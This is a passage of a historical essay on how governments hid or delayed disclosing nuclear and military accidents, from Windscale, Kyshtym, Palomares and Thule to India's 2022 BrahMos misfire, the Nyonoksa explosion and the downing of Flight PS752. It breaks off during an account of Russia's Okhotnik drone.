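Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl both happened in a one-party state that censored its newspapers, but democracies have concealed information about accidents too. Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 allow a fairer comparison of the two systems, because both happened at works that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. On 29 September, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet site near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Eleven days later, staff at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, found one of their two reactors on fire. Britain announced its accident within days but kept the full investigation secret for thirty years, while the Soviet government admitted nothing until 1989.

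### Windscale

The Windscale reactors were huge blocks of graphite loaded with uranium and cooled by fans that blew air through them and up tall chimneys. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as a burst of heat. The staff therefore warmed the graphite from time to time to release the energy gradually. During one such heating, on 8 October, they applied nuclear heating a second time. At least one cartridge, probably of uranium, then burst and caught fire. The staff discovered the fire on 10 October and put it out with water the next day.

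Officials dealt quickly with the main danger to the public. On 12 October they found radioactive iodine in local milk at up to eight times the safe limit. The site's health physicists had to set that limit themselves because no official one existed. Batten (2011), in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*, describes how police and the Milk Marketing Board woke farmers that night to stop them sending out their milk. By 15 October the ban on local milk covered about 200 square miles. After Chernobyl, the Politburo did not hear its agriculture chief's warning about milk until the twelfth day.

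*The Times* reported the ban on 14 October, though it called the fire a "mishap" and the radiation harmless. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, suppressed the investigation, but newspapers reported the fire itself. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell therefore overstated the secrecy when he later wrote that Macmillan had decided not to let the British public know about the fire.

Sir William Penney, who led Britain's nuclear weapons scientists, ran the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people in nine days and finished its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October. The Atomic Energy Authority, which owned the site, wanted to publish the report in full, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Macmillan thought the report ruthlessly honest and refused. On 8 November he told the House of Commons that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard,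 1957), and presented a white paper with what he called a "less technical version" of the findings.

Macmillan's main worry was the United States. Congress had ended the wartime nuclear partnership with Britain in 1946, and President Eisenhower had just agreed to ask Congress to revive it. The Sellafield engineer Daxue Sun quotes Macmillan as writing that publication might endanger the chance of getting Congress to agree. Macmillan also had copies of the report recalled. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, found Macmillan's own copy in the files. In *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998), she recalled that his private secretary had told him he would not want to read anything so technical, but that he had marked every page in red ink.

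Macmillan also had to consider Britain's nuclear industry. The broadcast *Windscale accident papers released* (Taylor, 1988) reported that he ordered the rewrite after warnings about public confidence in nuclear power. In the Commons, an opposition member reminded him how much Britain hoped to earn by exporting power stations. Macmillan replied that Windscale was a military installation of an entirely different kind, and that such accidents could not happen at civil installations.

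Britain and the United States signed their agreement on nuclear weapons in 1958, and it is still in force. It is doubtful that secrecy about Windscale helped bring it about. Arnold thinks Britain's success in designing a hydrogen bomb did most to persuade the Americans.

The white paper was more accurate than the long suppression might suggest. It gave Penney's main finding, that the staff had applied the second heating too soon and too fast. When the files opened, a minister told Parliament that they contained nothing new about the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard (1988)). But Penney had also strongly criticised the organisation and equipment, and the public version gave the impression that the operators had been careless. Newspapers looked for people to blame, and at least one named a man who had been absent throughout. Arnold's history called the fire "an accident waiting to happen",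 in a reactor with too few instruments for the job. She recalled that a well-known man had pressed her to leave out how unfairly the government had treated the workers. In Vienna in 1986, Soviet experts similarly dwelt on the operators' violations and left out the control rods.

Macmillan even withheld the report from Sir Christopher Hinton, one of the people in Britain with the most practical use for it, since he had built the piles and now ran the electricity industry.

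In 1983 it emerged that radiological health officials had not known that the fire released polonium, a highly radioactive metal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Recklessness and deceit in Britain's nuclear industry* explained that mentioning it would have revealed how Britain made its hydrogen bomb. Yet the information had been in print since 1958, when two papers by the Authority's own staff mentioned the polonium, one of them in the journal *Nature*, as a minister pointed out in Hansard (1988). Radioactive strontium had also leaked earlier in 1957. Lord Hatch, citing Macmillan's papers, told the House of Lords that the leak had affected over 800 farms and that the government had concealed it while people drank the milk (Hansard (1989)). If he was right, the government did not always act as promptly as it did when it banned milk that October.

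British law opened most government papers after thirty years, so Penney's report became public in January 1988, a year after Macmillan died. Arnold persuaded officials to release the Windscale files together instead of a few at a time, although they held back a limited number.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Macmillan decided to be secretive about one accident. American officials didn't have to decide case by case, because they had a standing policy of neither confirming nor denying where nuclear weapons were. An enemy who doesn't know which ships and bases have nuclear weapons must plan to attack all of them, and a thief or saboteur doesn't know where to start.

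The policy also helps allied governments whose voters dislike nuclear weapons, because they can welcome an American warship without asking what is on board. This arrangement fails when an ally insists on an answer. In 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship was carrying nuclear weapons. The United States later suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand.

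Accidents are an exception, but in the 1960s and 1970s it was a loose one. According to the Pentagon's accident summaries, reprinted by the Center for Defense Information, officials might or might not reveal a weapon's presence, depending on "the possibility of public hazard or alarm". An official could cite "alarm" to justify either announcing the weapon, to calm people who already suspected it was there, or saying nothing, to avoid worrying people who did not. Officials applied this rule differently to the hydrogen bombs that American forces lost in the Pacific, Spain and Greenland within little more than two years.

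### A bomb lost near Japan

On 5 December 1965 sailors on the aircraft carrier *Ticonderoga* were moving an A-4 Skyhawk jet when it rolled off a lift into the Pacific. It sank with its pilot, Lieutenant Douglas Webster, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb. The Navy did not announce the loss of the bomb.

The Pentagon first disclosed the accident in 1981, in a list of nuclear weapon accidents, and gave its location as "more than 500 miles from land". That distance could be correct only if islands were not counted as land. Researchers obtained the ship's logs under the US Freedom of Information Act and found that the jet had gone down about 70 miles from the nearest Japanese island, according to the 1989 press article *Classified Top Secret*. The environmental group Greenpeace published the records in May 1989, and *Newsweek* carried the story. The Pentagon then accepted a distance of about 80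 miles, according to Deseret News' *1965 N-bomb on Pacific floor poses no danger, U.S. says*.

Many Japanese were outraged, and the story led most of the country's newspapers. Within days the Defense Department conceded in a four-paragraph report to the Japanese embassy that the bomb had leaked radioactive material, but maintained that it was harmless. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost H-Bomb Leaked Radioactivity but Is Harmless, U.S. Tells Japan* reported that Japan's foreign minister accepted this but wanted an investigation to calm the public.

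The distance mattered mainly because the *Ticonderoga* was on its way to the Japanese port of Yokosuka, and Japanese governments had long told voters that they did not allow nuclear weapons into the country. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Nuclear Threat at Sea* admitted that it was tempting to think Japanese officials were only pretending to be surprised. An official Japanese panel lent this some support in 2010, when it confirmed that the Japanese and American governments had long had a tacit understanding that let American ships call at Japanese ports with nuclear weapons aboard. An honest account of the accident would therefore have embarrassed both governments.

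### Palomares

On 17 January 1966, six weeks after the *Ticonderoga* accident, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering plutonium. A third bomb landed largely intact, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean.

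Nobody could hide the crash, and within days the Air Force admitted that the bomber had been carrying nuclear weapons. But it would not admit that one was missing, even though a fleet was searching for it offshore. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), which introduces a State Department history of the accident, describes Air Force press officers telling reporters that they had not yet found "the thing that is not a bomb".

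American officials disagreed about keeping silent. A diplomat at the scene recalled in an oral history collected by ADST, an association that interviews former American diplomats, that the admiral in charge of the search wanted nothing to do with the press. The diplomat thought the only secret there was the bomb itself, and kept cabling Washington to ask for a more realistic policy. Communist radio stations were already broadcasting their own version to the villagers, and the film *Thunderball*, in which James Bond hunts for stolen nuclear weapons under the sea, was in cinemas.

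Defense Department officials first acknowledged the missing weapon on 2 March, 44 days after the collision, according to The Press' *Admission by U.S* (1966). They also said the explosions had spread radioactive material over an area of about 100 feet. Brookings' *The Palomares Broken Arrow, January 1966* estimates that the clean-up eventually involved some 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, so the officials had seriously understated the contamination.

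In April the Navy raised the fourth bomb from a depth of more than 850 metres and let photographers take pictures of it beside American and Spanish officers. The pictures were among the first published of an American hydrogen bomb. After weeks of denials, a statement alone might not have convinced people that the Navy had found the bomb.

Spain was a dictatorship under Francisco Franco and had no free press to inform the villagers or challenge the United States. The pressure to say more came largely from foreign reporters and hostile radio stations.

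### Thule and the Danish secret

On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice seven miles from Thule Air Base in Greenland, which was part of Denmark. One of the crew died. The conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. Within about a day, the US government announced the crash and admitted that the bomber was carrying nuclear weapons.

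This was awkward for Denmark, which was about to hold an election and whose declared policy was to have no nuclear weapons on its territory. The prime minister, Jens Otto Krag, and his foreign minister, Hans Tabor, insisted that the policy covered Greenland. The *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian records that American officials understood Danish policy very differently. The two governments needed four months of talks to reach a new agreement.

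The Americans had reason to be surprised. In November 1957 an earlier Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, had given their ambassador a secret letter that raised no objection to the possible storage of special munitions in Greenland, and they took this as consent. They kept nuclear weapons at Thule from 1958 to 1965. These included 48 warheads for anti-aircraft missiles, according to the Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate*. After 1965, the only nuclear weapons there were on bombers flying overhead. The bomber that crashed was on a top-secret mission to watch over the base's early-warning radar.

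The Danish side of the secret lasted until 1995. Former workers at the base feared that contamination from the crash had made them ill, and the journalist Poul Brink spent years investigating. Their pressure and newly released documents led the government to search its files. In June it gave parliament a four-page report that confirmed the flights and blamed Hansen, who had died in 1960. On 29 June the foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, was glad to tell reporters that there had been no nuclear weapons in Greenland itself. Two weeks later he had to announce that there had been about 50, according to The Copenhagen Post. Petersen had probably not been lying. When very few officials know a secret, all of them can leave government before it comes out, and their successors then deny it in good faith.

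Suspicion also persisted after the disclosure. A recent account, *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026), still says that investigators could account for only three of the four bombs. Danish politicians had heard the same claim, and in 2009 the foreign minister asked for an independent study of the documents. Christensen (2009) concluded that no bomb was missing and that an underwater search in 1968 was for a weapon component. But after the reversal of 1995, Danish government denials no longer had much credibility.

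These three accidents happened to the same armed forces under the same policy, so the form of government cannot explain why American officials took about a day to admit that nuclear weapons were involved at Thule and more than fifteen years in the case of the *Ticonderoga*. The chance of exposure can explain much of the difference, because Spanish villagers and Danish base workers knew that a bomber had crashed near them, while only a disciplined crew saw the Skyhawk go over the side. The danger to bystanders was also much smaller in the deep ocean, so officials could tell themselves that silence hurt nobody.

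### Kyshtym, and the experts who did not believe it

The Soviet accident of 1957 had a simple cause that was hard to guess from abroad. The cooling failed in an underground tank of liquid waste from making plutonium, and the waste heated up and dried out until the salts in it exploded. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area without telling them why.

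The outside world learned of the explosion almost by accident. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned it in *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), a *New Scientist* article mostly about the role of scientists in Soviet society. He had assumed that Western specialists already knew about it. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale, dismissed the story as rubbish.

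Medvedev then looked for proof in Soviet scientific journals. Ecologists had published many studies of plants, fish and other animals living with radioactive strontium, but did not say where or how the contamination had happened. He worked out from the species, dates and lake sizes that the studies described a large area of the Urals. Scientists at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, read the same literature and broadly agreed with him.

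Their counterparts at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, instead judged that "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor" and made worse by sloppy practices was more probable than a disaster. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes this conclusion and notes that Soviet files later showed that Medvedev was much closer to the truth.

The CIA had known for years that something had happened. In November 1977, after the agency had released some of its old reports under the Freedom of Information Act, The Press' *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (1977) reported a suggestion by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader that the CIA had kept quiet to avoid frightening Americans who lived near nuclear plants.

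The CIA's knowledge was patchy. A later agency memo wrongly described Kyshtym as a reactor accident. According to the memo, the agency's advisory panel on nuclear intelligence had proposed publishing an unclassified account to correct Medvedev's "greatly exaggerated" stories. The memo recommended against publishing one.

Moscow denied the accident until the last years of Soviet rule. In the late 1970s, visiting American safety officials asked about it several times and showed their hosts a *New York Times* article about it. According to a paper by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the Soviet officials said they knew nothing of such incidents. Some may have been telling the truth, since the weapons ministry told its civilian colleagues very little. The government acknowledged the explosion in 1989, nearly 32 years after it happened and three years after Chernobyl.

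### A submarine with two secrets

The Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific in March 1968 with 98 men and three nuclear missiles on board. The Soviet navy searched for weeks without success and announced nothing. The US Navy used recordings from its underwater microphones to find the wreck, nearly five kilometres down.

The CIA built a special ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to lift the submarine. As a cover story, the billionaire Howard Hughes claimed to be mining minerals from the seabed. In August 1974 the ship raised part of the hull, but the rest broke away and sank again. By then Washington was hiding the fact that it had taken part of a submarine whose loss Moscow was also hiding.

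Reporters found out early in 1975. William Colby, the CIA's director, persuaded several American news organisations to hold the story back, and they did so until the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it on 18 March. The next day President Gerald Ford discussed with his advisers whether to confirm it. The defence secretary wanted to acknowledge the bare facts. Colby reminded them that in 1960 Eisenhower had pushed Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, into a public confrontation by taking responsibility for the U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union, and he advised against putting the Soviet leadership under that kind of pressure again. Ford decided to say nothing, and Moscow complained privately but made no public protest.

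When a journalist asked the CIA for records of its efforts to hold back the story, the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any. This reply, first used about the location of nuclear weapons, had become a general way of refusing to answer. American lawyers still call it a "Glomar response".

### Why a rival stays silent

A rival that discovers a hidden accident may keep quiet, even though it seems to have every reason to announce it. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) examines a similar puzzle in wartime. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The Americans detected them, but neither government said so. Carson calls it "collusion" when one government detects another's secret intervention and chooses not to publicise or confirm it. The rivals seldom make a deal. Each usually sees that the other is keeping quiet and does the same, according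 to Lawfare's review of the book.

Carson attributes the silence to both governments' fear of escalation. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it might have demanded a wider war, and a president who preferred a limited one would have found that demand harder to refuse. Summarising the argument in a 2019 review, Shulsky describes the silence as a way to avoid stirring up hawkish opinion on either side. A government that passes up an easy propaganda victory also shows its rival that it wants to keep the conflict limited. Carson told E-International Relations that adversaries should often resist the temptation to score points by exposing one another.

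Carson's theory covers limited wars, not peacetime accidents, but its logic could still apply when publicity would force a rival to react, as Colby feared. A rival may also keep quiet for more ordinary reasons. Announcing what it knows could reveal a spy, a listening post or the quality of its satellite pictures. It may also use the same technology at home and not want to worry its own citizens.

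These explanations predict different behavior. A government that fears escalation should keep quiet even after its source is publicly known, and should care less about an old accident than a new one. A government protecting a source should say more once the source is exposed or obsolete. A government protecting its own industry should say little about reactors and nuclear waste, but talk freely about an accident with a technology it has given up.

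K-129 is the best case for Carson's explanation. Anderson had already made the salvage public, and Ford still kept quiet for a reason very close to the one Carson gives. But the CIA also had a practical motive for silence, because it hoped to go back for the rest of the submarine that summer. The Soviet leaders also had reason to keep quiet, since a protest would have meant admitting that they had lost a missile submarine and that the Americans had found it first.

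Carson's theory fits Kyshtym poorly. The explosion was twenty years old by the late 1970s, and it's hard to see what crisis an announcement could have caused. American regulators kept asking their Soviet hosts about it, so apparently nobody had told them to collude. Nader's theory about the nuclear industry is more plausible, since Los Alamos prepared its sceptical study for the Department of Energy, which was responsible for much similar waste. But the CIA memo counts against it. The agency's advisers thought the facts would sound less frightening than Medvedev's version, and an agency that mainly wanted to reassure Americans about nuclear power would have taken their advice. Reluctance to reveal sources, or plain habit, explains the memo better. Honest error may explain much of what the scientists wrote. They found it hard to believe that a waste tank could do so much damage, just as Meselson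 found it hard to believe that inhaled anthrax could take six weeks to appear.

The American response to the Sverdlovsk accident is the clearest case of a rival not keeping quiet. The State Department publicly accused Moscow a day after raising the matter privately. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, so it had no industry to protect. It could also make the accusation without publishing its satellite pictures. Relations had already collapsed over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which left little cooperation to preserve. Carson's theory can account for this only with the added condition that rivals must have something worth preserving before they collude.

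The safest general explanation for a rival's silence is therefore that it was protecting its sources. Fear of escalation matters most when the events involve the rival's own secret operation. There are too few cases to test this strictly, so it is a judgement about plausibility.

A government that is mainly hiding an accident from its own public can also keep the secret after a rival finds out, if the rival stays quiet. The CIA knew about Kyshtym, but this did the Soviet leaders little harm as long as the agency kept it to itself. The model of what a government loses by hiding an accident has to allow for such silence, because it assumes that the government suffers once outsiders find out.

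### How the regimes differed

| Accident | Admission lag | Main fact hidden longest | Until | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Nearly 32 years | The explosion itself | 1989 | Political opening, after an exile's articles |
| Windscale, 1957 | Four days at most | The full investigation | 1988 | An archive law |
| *Ticonderoga*, 1965 | More than 15 years | Where the bomb sank | 1989 | Researchers using freedom of information |
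| Palomares, 1966 | Days for the crash | That a bomb was missing | March 1966 | Reporters and a visible search |
| Thule, 1968 | About a day | Danish consent to nuclear weapons | 1995 | Sick workers, a journalist and old files |

Britain, the United States and Denmark all hid accidents, so concealment is not limited to dictatorships. The *Ticonderoga* case shows that a democracy can keep an entire accident secret for years when it happens out of public view. Democracies were not always much quicker to disclose the full truth either, as Britain released Penney's report only a year before the Soviet Union admitted the Kyshtym accident.

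But Macmillan suppressed an argument about blame after the milk was off the market and the fire was in the newspapers, while the Soviet government hid the explosion itself from the people it was evacuating. A British government could hardly have hidden the Windscale fire, because farmers wanted to know who would pay for their milk and could complain to a newspaper or a member of parliament. This fits the statistical studies of disease reporting, in which a free press is associated with faster disclosure. Democracies seem to differ from other governments more in how much of an accident they can expect to hide than in how much they want to hide.

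The institutions that are supposed to expose secrets performed unevenly. The British opposition was gentle. Its leader, Hugh Gaitskell, thanked the Authority for its care and asked only whether later inquiries would publish their reports. When one of his colleagues asked for an independent committee, Macmillan replied that nearly every real expert worked for the Authority. A free press and a parliament have limited ability to expose accidents when the state employs nearly everyone who understands the technology.

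Courts contributed least to disclosure. In the Glomar litigation, American judges accepted that an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has records, provided that it explains why. Journalists revealed more, though some of them also withheld the K-129 story at Colby's request. The most dependable source of facts was old records, obtained through archive laws, freedom of information requests and ministries' searches of their own files.

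Soviet citizens had no such laws, so the facts usually came out only when an émigré revealed them, a foreign detector picked up the accident, or the leadership changed. Democracies' secrets are also easier to count, because their archives open on a schedule while Russia's military files are still largely closed. The true gap between the regimes is therefore probably wider than the table suggests.

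Archive laws also have a weakness as a deterrent, because a minister who withholds a report for thirty years can expect to be retired or dead when it appears, as Macmillan was. A freedom of information request can expose a cover-up while the officials responsible still have careers to lose, but only if the requester already suspects that something was hidden.

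## Missiles and drones that left their operators' control

The US Navy could conceal the loss of the *Ticonderoga*'s hydrogen bomb for more than fifteen years because no outsider saw the bomb sink. A missile or drone that strays in flight is much harder to hide, since a rival may track it on radar, film it from the ground or recover the wreckage. Between 2019 and 2024, India, Russia and Iran all had accidents of roughly this kind, and foreigners had good evidence of each within about a day. Officials still delayed, denied or said nothing, and were more successful in hiding the causes of the accidents than the accidents themselves.

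### A missile crosses the border

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. The missile's speed, range and debris suggested it was a BrahMos, a supersonic model that India developed with Russia.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the missile's flight from official statements and social media. At 6:43 p.m. Pakistani time, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object near Sirsa, 104 kilometres inside India. It flew south-west for 70 or 80 kilometres, turned north-west and crossed the border about three minutes after it was detected. At 6:50 it crashed near the small city of Mian Channu. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so the Indian crew could not stop it in flight. A Pakistani air vice-marshal said it flew at 40,000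 feet, while airliners in the area were at 35,000 to 42,000 feet, according to Dawn's *'India to explain what happened in Mian Channu,' says DG ISPR* (2022).

Pakistan's military claimed to have followed the missile from its "point of origin near Sirsa". Indian officials replied that the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists thinks India was probably right, because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. At the speed Pakistan reported, the missile would have covered that distance in three or four minutes, so Pakistan's radar operators probably missed about a third of the flight.

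The two sides also disagreed about where the missile was going. Pakistani officers thought it had been heading for an Indian firing range before it turned. Indian defence sources said it was following the route it would have taken in a war, but that "certain factors" had kept any stored target out of danger. The crew may have loaded the turning points of a wartime route without choosing a final target, in which case the Pakistani operators were watching part of a real attack plan.

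### Two days without a call

The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistani officials said India had not used it to warn them. The first local reports were of a private aircraft crash. On 10 March Major General Babar Iftikhar, the Pakistani military's spokesman, held a press conference where officers gave the flight's times and showed a map of its path. He called the object "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain it.

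India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened, although India had promised in a 1991 agreement to report airspace violations without delay. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) describes a three-paragraph statement that called the incident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

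Christopher Clary, a political scientist who studies South Asia, offered two possible reasons for India's silence in War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*. Indian officials may have hoped that Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris, or they may not have known where it had gone. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, gave some support to the second reason when he told parliament that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, though he did not say how much later. Neither reason explains the wait after Iftikhar's press conference, since Indian officials then knew where the missile was and who had it. They may have needed that time to agree on a statement.

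Meanwhile, Pakistan's air force reportedly grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert in case something worse followed. The bases stayed on alert until 14 March, three days after India's admission, so Pakistani commanders evidently did not consider the admission enough reason to end the alert.

### Why Pakistan held back

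Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike but did not carry it out, according to reports cited by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Clary cites similar accounts, in which the authorities dropped the idea after inspecting the crash site and finding no meaningful damage. The missile had damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody.

The circumstances also pointed to an accident. South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* notes that Pakistan saw no matching Indian troop movements and intercepted no suspicious communications. Iftikhar said there was nothing sensitive at Mian Channu, and a single unarmed missile aimed at nothing in particular made little sense as an attack. Relations between India and Pakistan were fairly calm at the time. Zia Mian and M. V. Ramana, two physicists who write about nuclear risks, argued in Scientific American that during a crisis, Pakistan's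 military might have read the same launch as deliberate.

India and Pakistan had been through such a crisis in 2019, when their air forces fought over Kashmir and India reportedly threatened missile strikes. Pakistani officers said they did not try to shoot the missile down in 2022 because their peacetime procedures differ from their wartime ones. If it had arrived during the 2019 crisis, they might have been following different procedures and been less patient.

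India's silence contributed nothing to Pakistan's restraint. Pakistan used its own radar, its own intelligence and the impact site on its territory to work out that the launch was probably an accident. This took time that its commanders might not have had in a crisis.

Pakistan objected to India's silence as much as to the missile itself. *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch*, in Dawn, reproduces the questions its foreign ministry issued on 12 March. The ministry asked why India had waited for Pakistan to announce the incident, whether Indian crews kept missiles ready to fire during maintenance, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It also demanded a joint investigation. Pakistan's national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, asked whether the launch had been "something more intentional" and said it was hard to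 believe anything the Indian government said.

Yusuf had an obvious interest in embarrassing India, but the difficulty he raised was real, because a government that had fired a missile on purpose to test Pakistan's defences would also have called it an accident. A joint investigation might have settled whether the launch was deliberate, but it would have shown Pakistani officers how India stores, connects and programs its missiles. India held its own inquiry instead.

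### From a malfunction to three culprits

India's explanation kept changing. The first statement mentioned routine maintenance, and Singh told parliament on 15 March about "maintenance and inspection". The next day, a leading Indian newspaper reported that a simulation exercise had gone wrong. Officials then began to blame human error instead of a malfunction.

India had a commercial reason to prefer human error as the explanation for the BrahMos missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022. In January 2022 it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for $375 million, its largest defence export contract, and a buyer will worry less about a careless Indian crew than about a missile that can launch itself. The official account blamed the operators, as official accounts did after Windscale and Chernobyl. The Indian account may still be true, because crews do make mistakes.

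On 23 August, more than five months after the launch, the air force dismissed three officers. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reported that the air force blamed the launch on their "deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures". The next day, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in *Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident* (2022) that India was using individual error to cover up faults in its whole system, and repeated its demand for a joint investigation.

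More detail came out because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court to challenge his dismissal. The air force replied that a convoy had been due to move as part of an inspection, and that its commander had not ensured that all the missiles' "combat connectors" were unplugged first. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) quotes the air force as saying that the crew knew about the connectors but did not stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act". Sharma maintains that he was in no position to prevent the launch and has complained of "blatant gaps and ambiguities". The air force's account also does not explain how the launch got past the missile's mechanical and software locks. Indian defence sources had said that somebody would have to bypass them.

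In March 2023 a government lawyer told the judges that India had "stood embarrassed before the international community" and that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. This was far franker than the statement of 11 March 2022. The government was arguing that Sharma deserved to lose his job, so stressing the danger of the accident helped its case. The case was still open in April 2025, when the court postponed it until September.

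Sharma's lawsuit produced facts that Pakistan's diplomats had failed to get. He had served in the unit and was trying to recover his career, and the air force could not defend his dismissal without saying what he had done wrong. American courts did little to open up the CIA's Glomar files, but the people suing in those cases were outsiders.

### The monitoring stations that went quiet

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian missile test site on the White Sea, killed at least five people. The defence ministry described an accident with a liquid-fuelled rocket engine. Two days later Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, disclosed that the work had involved "isotopic power sources". DFRLab's *Possible Nuclear Catastrophe in Russia Under Tight Kremlin Control* (2019) notes that the ministry had omitted the nuclear connection.

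Specialists at the James Martin Center, a research institute in California, concluded that the weapon was the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Staff at a Russian nuclear centre said the device could have been either a small reactor or a "nuclear battery", according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*. Such a battery makes electricity from the heat of decaying radioactive material, without a chain reaction.

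Outsiders had two kinds of physical evidence, and the first was vibration. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network to detect secret nuclear tests, confirmed that one seismic station and three stations that record very low-frequency sound had registered an event, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. Those instruments can show when and where an explosion happened, but not whether it involved a reactor.

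The CTBTO's network includes stations that collect radioactive particles from the air. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) explains how laboratories use the radiation from these particles to work out what kind of source they came from. A wind map then helps to locate the source. Radiation had briefly risen in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, so there may have been particles to collect.

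Each country operates the network's stations on its own soil. Within days of the explosion, at least four of Russia's seven stations, including the two nearest to Nyonoksa, stopped sending data. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". A deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, then said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was not a matter for the CTBTO. The Moscow Times repeated a claim by an unnamed source in the nuclear industry that the stations may have been stopped on purpose to hide which isotopes the accident had released.

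Arms Control Wonk's *Guest Post* (2019) considers the odds that several detectors would fail independently at once. If, for illustration, each of the seven is out of order 5 percent of the time, the chance that four or more are down on a given day is about 1 in 5,000. A fault in a shared network could have disabled several at once, as the Russian officials claimed, but it would have had to occur within days of the accident for which the data mattered most. Ryabkov's argument that Russia had no duty to send the data also fits poorly with the claim that it was trying to send them.

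In 1986, detectors in Sweden, outside Moscow's control, registered the fallout from Chernobyl. Russia had more control over the monitoring stations in 2019, but if it interrupted their data on purpose, it did so clumsily. The stations normally sent data automatically, so the interruption drew attention in a way that a ministry's routine silence would not have. It deprived foreign specialists of some measurements and gave them a new reason to think that those measurements would have been significant.

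### Three days of denial in Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with two surface-to-air missiles shortly after it left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq hours earlier, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. The missiles that hit the airliner went where their operators aimed them, so this is a borderline case of loss of control. Iran says the operators mistook the airliner for an incoming missile, and no evidence shows that the state ordered an attack on it.

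On the day of the crash, a spokesman for Iran's roads ministry blamed an engine fire. The head of civil aviation, Ali Abedzadeh, said Iran had found the flight recorders but would not give them to Boeing or the Americans. The Government of Canada's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* calls these first statements uncoordinated. Many of the passengers were Canadian or travelling to Canada, and on 9 January the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said several sources pointed to an Iranian missile. An Iranian government spokesman called this "a great lie" and "psychological warfare", according to the Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims. Then a video that appeared to show a missile hitting the aircraft spread on social media. On 11 January Iran admitted that its forces had shot the airliner down by accident.

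Abedzadeh and the roads ministry may not have known what the Guards had done. That excuse weakened after Trudeau spoke, because any official who repeated the denial from then on had good reason to suspect it was false.

Iran kept much more control over the explanation. In June 2021, Canadian investigators found that Iran's final report, published that March, fell well short of a credible account of how and why the Guards had fired. FDD (2021), an American think tank, noted that the investigators also acknowledged that "only Iran has full access to the evidence, crash site, and witnesses". Foreign intelligence and a passer-by's phone could establish that a missile had hit the aircraft, but not what the operators saw on their screens or what their commanders had told them.

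### A drone shot down by its own side

The Okhotnik is an experimental Russian stealth drone that weighs more than 20 tonnes and is the size of a fighter jet. Russia had only a handful. On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter followed one over the front line near the Ukrainian city of Kostiantynivka and shot it down. Videos were online the same day, and The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* identified the aircraft from the wreckage within hours.

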